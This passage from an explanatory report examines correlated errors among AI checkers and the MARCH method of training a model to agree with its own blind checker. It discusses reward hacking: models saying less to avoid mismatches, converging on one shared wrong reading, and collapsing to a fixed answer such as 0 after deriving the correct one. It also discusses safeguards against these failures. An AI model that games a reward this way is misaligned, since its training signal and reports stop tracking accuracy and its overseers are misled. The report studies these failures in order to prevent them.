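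Using other models helped only slightly, because they were wrong in the same direction. All fifteen overestimated quantities below around two million and underestimated larger ones. After the researchers removed this trend, the usual errors of two models on the same questions still had a correlation of 0.60–0.69. Averaging fifteen models with independent biases would shrink the overall bias by a factor of about √15 = 3.9, but averaging these models did not shrink it at all, because their overall biases all had the same sign. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that used only one of those models, but no mixture was better than the most accurate model.

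In the study, five copies of a model saw each other's estimates and revised their own. The spread between their estimates fell by 93%, but the error they had in common hardly changed. Someone who saw only the final estimates would find near-perfect agreement among answers that were about as wrong as before.

These models had no documents, did not use extended reasoning and were small by current standards, at 3 to 72 billion parameters. A checker that can read the filing should have a much smaller usual error on most questions. The division still applies to repeated document checks, where a vote removes occasional slips but not a misreading that occurs in every run.

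Consistent replies are weak evidence on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 graduate students put science and mathematics questions to models 50 times each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies to a difficult science question agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini but no more accurate. Both models date from 2025, so the 48% figure may not hold for newer ones. In a smaller test, two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance.

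### The effective number of checks

If each of k checkers is wrong with the same probability, and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent checkers that would carry as much information:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If each error has variance v, the average of k independent errors has variance v/k. A correlation of ρ between the errors makes them cancel less, which multiplies that variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. The average then varies as much as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent errors. This effective number is k when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. As k grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.5, no number of checkers can reduce the variance more than two independent ones would.

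For k = 8 and ρ = 0.53, the effective number is 8/4.71 = 1.70. These values come from *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote eight answers to each of almost 25,000 mathematics problems, and one rule-based program marked them all against a known answer. The correlation is between that program's errors on the eight answers to one problem, not between the errors of eight checkers. If the program misreads one answer written as a fraction, it is likely to misread the other seven as well. The correlation was strong for fractions, square roots and symbolic expressions, and close to zero for answers that differed only in how they gave a unit. Part of it may reflect how hard the problem was, which Xin did not separate out. A second marking program would not make the first one's errors more independent of each other.

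*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is a closer match for separate models. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Five of them were already worth 1.96 independent models.

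All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Each model alone was right about 68% of the time. Nine independent models with that accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and the figures imply that they gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22. The majority vote scored 72.0%, barely above the best single model's 71.8%.

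People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Kohli sorted the items by how much people disagreed, as a measure of difficulty, and found that difficulty accounted for only 7–14% of the gap between the actual vote and an independent one. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap on any data set tested, even when they could use the right answers.

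An effective number is useful as a warning, but it doesn't predict how accurate a group will be. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the three leading models were equivalent to only 1.41 independent models, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding the three Gemini models raised the effective number to 1.88 but lowered the vote's accuracy to 90.0%. Adding the five small models as well raised the effective number to 3.83 and the accuracy to 91.5%, which was still lower than the original three models' accuracy.

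The formula also uses a single average for ρ. A group in which three members always fail together and the rest fail independently can have the same average as a group in which all members' failures overlap slightly. A unanimous answer may still be more reliable in one group than in the other. To judge one generator and one checker, it is better to directly estimate the three probabilities given at the start of this section.

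### Estimating shared errors from known answers

A direct estimate requires a set of questions with independently established answers. The generator and the checker each answer every question, and a person or program sorts the results into the five groups in the worked table: both right, only the generator wrong, only the checker wrong, both wrong with different answers, and both wrong with the same answer. The main result is the share of the generator's errors for which the checker gave the same wrong answer. This share combines the last two factors of the formula.

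Suppose the set has 500 questions, the generator gets 50 wrong, and the checker gives the same wrong answer to 18 of those. The estimated share of errors that pass is then 36%. This estimate uses only the 50 errors, so it is much less precise than the size of the set suggests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 50%. Testing a more accurate generator requires a larger set because it makes fewer errors.

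Agreement rates cannot replace the known answers. In the second worked case, the two sides agreed on 89.6% of questions, and 4.0% of the agreed answers were wrong. Two systems with independent errors, each wrong 5.4% of the time, would also agree on 89.6% of questions, but only 0.2% of their agreed answers would be wrong. The comparer's log would look the same in both cases. Adding more questions without known answers would make the estimate of the agreement rate more precise, but it would not help distinguish the two cases.

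The test set needs mistakes that the generator made by itself, on documents like those it will work with. Planted errors are easier to score because whoever plants them knows where they are, but they don't measure how often the checker repeats the generator's own mistakes. If someone changes a correct 43.8 to 61.2, the checker has no particular reason to answer 61.2 as well, so it will expose nearly every planted error. The errors that pass a blind check come from confusing tables, ambiguous wording or misconceptions that both models have, and a random change has none of these causes.

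If the answer key comes from a model that makes the same mistakes, shared errors will count as right answers. A few random errors in the key do less damage. When Hossain and colleagues reversed between 1% and 10% of the answers in their key, the estimated correlation only moved from 0.208 to 0.226.

Some of the overlap between two models' errors comes from the questions themselves. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, any two models that get it wrong will probably choose it, so their agreement is little evidence that those two are especially alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's overlap with the overlap expected from other models' answers to the same question. A much larger overlap than expected suggests that a different checker would help, while one no larger than expected suggests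 that most available checkers would give the same wrong answer. The unadjusted overlap is still the right figure for estimating how many errors pass the check, because an error that every model makes passes as easily as one that only two models make.

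## What happens when a model is trained to agree with a blind checker?

In the checks described so far, a person goes back to the evidence when there is a mismatch. Training instead rewards the generator when the checker agrees, so that agreement becomes more common. Li and colleagues built MARCH to train a model this way, and the model's scores rose considerably. But a model can also earn the reward by stating fewer facts, or by making the same mistake as both generator and checker.

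### One model, three roles and one reward

For each training query, the same model writes an answer, draws questions from it, and answers those questions from the documents without seeing its first answer. The reward is

R = 0 if all the checker's answers equal the generator's, and −1 otherwise.

An answer with one mismatch among twenty figures gets the same −1 as an answer with twenty mismatches.

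The model learns from this reward through reinforcement learning. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible token. A separate network, the critic, predicts the reward. If the critic predicts −0.6 and the answer gets 0, the answer did better than predicted, so the training step makes its tokens slightly more probable. If the answer gets −1, the step makes them less probable. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits the changes. Li and colleagues train on 32 queries at a time and go through the training data once.

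The model learns from two texts per query, the generator's answer and the checker's reply, and both get the same reward. Training does not use the question writer's text, but all three roles share one set of weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so training changes the question writer too.

This process rewards agreement without using the right answers. Suppose the filing gives revenue as 43.8 million, the generator writes 48.3, and the checker answers 43.8. Both texts get −1, so the training step makes the checker's correct reply less likely along with the generator's wrong one. If the checker had also answered 48.3, both would have gotten 0. The method works only if the right answer is usually the easiest one for both roles to agree on, which is plausible for a figure stated plainly in a document.

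### Results for Llama 3.1 8B

Li and colleagues trained one version of the model on 4,721 biomedical questions and another on 9,000 general questions that require combining facts from several documents. The table gives the percentage of responses that a judge model classified as consistent with the evidence. RAGTruth, FaithBench and FACTS Grounding all test for unsupported statements.

| Test | Before training | Biomedical data | General data |
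|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 71.33 | 86.67 | 92.67 |
| RAGTruth, text written from data (Data2Txt) | 48.67 | 72.67 | 72.00 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 63.31 | 83.45 | 83.45 |
| FaithBench | 37.50 | 56.94 | 52.78 |
| Average of these four | 55.20 | 74.93 | 75.23 |
| FACTS Grounding | 57.09 | 85.23 | 80.12 |

A model can do well on these tests by saying little, so questions with known answers are a useful second measure. On three sets of such questions, average accuracy rose from 19.33% to 35.73% with the biomedical data and to 37.80% with the general data. This is evidence that the model did more than leave out risky statements.

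Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people would probably prefer, did better on the same questions, scoring 44.73% and 48.67% in the two settings. Its reward was not aimed at factual accuracy, so much of the original model's low score may have come from a problem that many kinds of training would fix, such as not following the expected answer format. Adding MARCH raised the scores to 49.60% and 53.60%, a gain of about five points in each setting.

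Li and colleagues also varied the reward and the training texts. Their alternative reward is minus the share of claims that the checker contradicts, so one contradicted claim in twenty lowers the reward by 0.05 instead of 1. The results below are for the general data, and the first two columns of scores are averages of the published figures.

| Reward | Texts trained on | RAGTruth and FACTS Grounding | Questions with known answers | All seven tests |
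|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 55.10 | 19.33 | 39.77 |
| Share of wrong claims | Generator's | 69.03 | 29.13 | 51.93 |
| Share of wrong claims | Generator's and checker's | 75.81 | 28.33 | 55.46 |
| All or nothing | Generator's | 79.55 | 31.60 | 59.00 |
| All or nothing | Generator's and checker's | 78.84 | 37.80 | 61.25 |

The all-or-nothing reward did better in every comparison. With that reward, adding the checker's replies to the training helped the model answer questions but did not reduce unsupported statements overall, and the model's FACTS Grounding score fell from 80.12 to 76.63. With the biomedical data, both measures improved.

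With the biomedical data, replacing the values 0 and −1 with 1 and 0 lowered the average over the seven tests from 59.06 to 50.42. The drop is surprising because the two scales differ only by a constant, which an accurate critic would cancel out. Li and colleagues suggest that penalties correct errors more strongly early in training, when full agreement is rare. They give no margins of error, so part of the gap could be variation between runs.

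### Weak points in the evaluation

The researchers tested a saved version of the model every 20 steps and reported the one with the highest average on the evaluation benchmarks. The training runs had roughly 150 and 280 steps, so they chose the best of about 7 or 14 versions by test score. Luck in that choice is unlikely to explain a gain of 20 points. Reporting only the best version could hide a decline later in training, but the published curves show accuracy rising steadily.

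The judge was a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, which saw each response together with the documents and the reference answer. MARCH justifies its blind checker by arguing that a verifier that sees the response tends to accept it. If so, this judge could also be too lenient, although the reference answers reduce that risk.

Each query's verdict was also a majority over eight generated responses, which can make a difference between models look larger. If a model gives a good response 60% of the time on every query, more than half of its eight responses will be good on 59% of queries. At 70%, the figure is 81%, so a 10-point gain in single responses would look more than twice as large. The paper takes its baseline scores from a public repository. If the untrained Llama model's score came from there too, the scores before and after training may come from different procedures.

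The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The untrained model's Data2Txt score is 48.67 in the main results and 28.67 in the comparison of rewards. Each table's average matches the score it lists, so this is not just a misprint in one cell. With 28.67, the starting average would be 50.20 instead of 55.20, and MARCH's gain would look larger. With the biomedical data, the trained model's score is 72.67 in the main results but 58.67 in the comparison of rewards, apparently for the same method. That 14-point gap is larger than most of the differences the comparison is meant to measure.

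### Saying less

If a response contains n claims and each has probability p of matching the checker, independently of the others, the chance of the full reward is pⁿ. With p = 0.9, a response with ten claims has a 35% chance and one with three claims has a 73% chance. To reach 73% with ten claims, the model would have to cut its error rate from 10% to about 3%, and leaving out seven claims is probably easier to learn. A response with no checkable claims satisfies the rule automatically.

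The reward based on the share of wrong claims creates less of this pressure, because its expected value is −(1 − p) however many claims the model makes. The model could still gain by dropping the claims it is least sure of.

Li and colleagues saw the number of questions fall gradually during training, and more steeply when they also trained on the checker's replies. They suggest that the strict penalty encourages the Proposer to leave out risky claims. But the training step never uses the Proposer's text, so the fall could also come from the generator writing fewer numbers. Counting the numbers in the responses would distinguish these explanations.

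The paper's remedy is to instruct the Proposer to write at least three questions, which largely stopped the decline. This minimum is low, since a response can still go from ten claims to three, and it applies to the questions, not the response. The Proposer can meet it by asking about trivial numbers or by splitting one range into two questions, as happened in the Guadeloupe example. The paper does not measure whether the trained model's answers leave out facts that a reader needs.

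The same problem has appeared in other work on training for factual accuracy. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models avoided errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only the share of correct facts raised that share by 24.7 percentage points. The answers did not get shorter, but some of the facts were less relevant to the question. In a comparison, the trained model's answers were preferred to the original model's only 43.5% of the time.

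### Agreeing on the same mistake

The other risk is that both roles settle on one wrong reading. Suppose a table has a column for each of two years, and the model sometimes reads the wrong one. Let g be the chance that the generator reads the right column and c the chance that the checker does. If the readings are independent,

P(match) = gc + (1 − g)(1 − c).

Suppose a model reads the correct one of two columns with probability g when it answers and c when it checks. With g = 0.3 and c = 0.6, the answers match 46% of the time. If c falls to 0.3, they match 58% of the time. Whenever g is below one half, the checker earns more reward by reading the correct column less often. Agreement reaches 100% whether both roles always read the correct column or both always read the wrong one. Because one model plays both roles, its initial habit matters a great deal. The two roles can still develop a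 common habit over thousands of cases, even though hiding the answer prevents the checker from copying it in any particular case.

Some evidence on training for agreement comes from experiments that reward a model for matching its own majority answer. They are only a partial guide to MARCH because they mostly use mathematics problems, with no documents and no question writer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, this worked about as well as training on the true answers, and at best it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on new problems.

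On the third, harder set, accuracy on new problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the agreement reward jumped. The model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. With training on the true answers instead, the model kept improving past that point. MARCH's runs ended after fewer steps, though with different data and settings, so they do not show what longer training would do.

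*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that, on a science question, worked out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the correct formula. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it received the full reward. Such damage does not always spread to other tasks. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model that had collapsed on mathematics did about as well as before on tests of code and general knowledge, probably because those tests do not use the same format for the final answer.

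The usual explanation is that majority rewards strengthen whichever answer the model already favors. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a version of this for a single question, showing that the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers. With all of them, performance rose and then fell, and the timing depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its accuracy. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

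Training a model to agree can also lower its accuracy. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, drew the same data as a chart in eight styles and asked models that read images about each version. Fine-tuning on the most common answer lowered accuracy in all five runs, by varying amounts. They explain this by how a model's wrong answers are spread. If no single wrong answer accounts for more than 1/L of the model's total chance of being wrong, any answer it gives more than 1/L of the time must be right. With errors spread evenly over three wrong answers, agreement above one third is enough. If all errors fall on one answer, even unanimous agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, because the model could be giving that wrong answer every time. Training for agreement concentrates the errors, so the same agreement rate is weaker evidence after training than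 before.

### Why wrong majorities can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why training toward the majority answer nevertheless often works. A training step combines many problems, and a problem's own label has little influence on how the model's answer to it changes. In the first batch of one run, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. The combined update still raised the model's chance of answering correctly on 82% of them, to a first approximation.

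Wrong labels do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions. Wilson and colleagues compared the update from altered labels with the update from true labels, using a measure that is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Reversing 20% of the labels at random left the measure at about 1. Reversing 20% by a rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29, and reversing about 30% by that rule made the update point away from the correct direction.

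A model may therefore improve when trained for agreement if it misreads tables in a different way each time, but taking the wrong column in every table with a certain layout is a harmful shared error. Even in Wilson and colleagues' own test, training on true labels worked better. Majority voting on 500 problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% correct after training on majority answers, and to 84.5% after training on true ones.

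### Training on examples of checking

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, use blind checking to prepare training examples instead of a reward. Their method, VeriFY, concerns trivia questions that a model answers from memory, and builds each example in five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A stronger model reads that answer and writes a related question to test it.
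3. The first model answers the test question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the test question and its answer in view.
5. The stronger model judges whether the two answers to the original question are consistent. If they are, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

Altinisik and colleagues then use the true answers to choose which examples to keep. They keep an example if the original answer was right and the judge found consistency, or if the answer was wrong and the judge found inconsistency. They discard cases in which the model consistently repeats a wrong answer, whereas MARCH would reward that agreement. They also leave wrong statements in the context but don't train the model to write them.

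The table shows how this training affected Llama 3.1 8B's results on the trivia test. Knowledge probing, the comparison method, trains a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Knowledge probing | 70.2% | 9.5% | 20.3% |
| VeriFY (best version) | 75.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |

VeriFY removed about a third of the wrong answers and lost fewer correct ones than knowledge probing did. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, wrong answers fell from 42.8% to 10.4% and correct answers fell by 5.4 percentage points, while abstentions rose from 0.1% to 37.9% of questions.

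The check is blind only while the training examples are being built. After training, the model writes all the steps in one text, so its first answer is in view when it answers the test question. Altinisik and colleagues did not compare their examples with ones where the test question was answered with the first answer in view, so the effect of blindness is unknown here too.

### Safeguards

Each of four safeguards deals with a different part of the problem.

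| Safeguard | Does it prevent shorter answers? | Does it prevent shared mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed checker | No | It stops the checker from changing, but the generator can learn its mistakes |
| A different model as checker | No | Only where the two models make different mistakes |
| Held-out questions with known answers | It can reveal them | It can reveal them |
| A measure of completeness | Yes, if it is hard to satisfy with filler | No |

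A fixed checker needs its own copy of the weights. MARCH has no fixed checker, because even when Li and colleagues trained only on the generator's text, the checker used the same changing weights. Shafayat and colleagues tried something similar to a fixed checker by taking all the majority answers from the original model before training. This made training much more stable, with comparable accuracy. But Wilson and colleagues found that although labels from the frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, the resulting updates contained much less of what the model would have learned from true labels. A fixed checker's mistakes also stay the same during training, so if it always misreads one type of table, the generator gets more reward by misreading it too.

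**A different model** used as the checker does not change as the generator is trained, and it may make different mistakes. It helps less if the two models share many errors, which can happen even when they come from different companies. Teams could also keep a second checker out of training and use it only for testing. If the generator's agreement with the training checker rises but its agreement with the test checker does not, the generator is probably learning the training checker's tendencies.

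**Held-out questions with known answers** are the most direct way to notice that agreement no longer tracks accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the problems in their hardest set and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on their other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small sample was enough. Such questions have to be separate from the final test, or using them to choose the stopping point will inflate the final score. They can detect a collapse but not prevent it. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a sufficiently large reward for varied answers prevented it in a small model. In some runs, a reward that prevented collapse was too small to reverse one that had already happened.

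Completeness needs its own measure because none of the other safeguards rewards a generator for including a fact. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA* tried two measures. Asking a judge to compare each new answer with the original model's did not meaningfully increase the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter new ones. Rewarding the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the original produced fuller answers but somewhat reduced accuracy.

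Rewarding a model for the number of claims it makes encourages padding. When *Learning to Reason for Factuality* gave a high weight to detail, the model made 88% more factual claims, but its answers won only 45.7% of comparisons. With a reward for relevance and none for detail, its answers won 54.4%. The fixed list of questions mentioned earlier as a safeguard against omissions would be harder to satisfy with filler, because an extra sentence about shop numbers does not answer a question about debts.

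Rewarding completeness alone causes the opposite failure. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to cover every item on a marking scheme wrote long answers with unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical questions, these answers beat the original model's answers 10.6% of the time. When the reward also required each part of the answer to be necessary and correct, the trained model's answers won 68.0% of the time. They were also shorter and had similar coverage.
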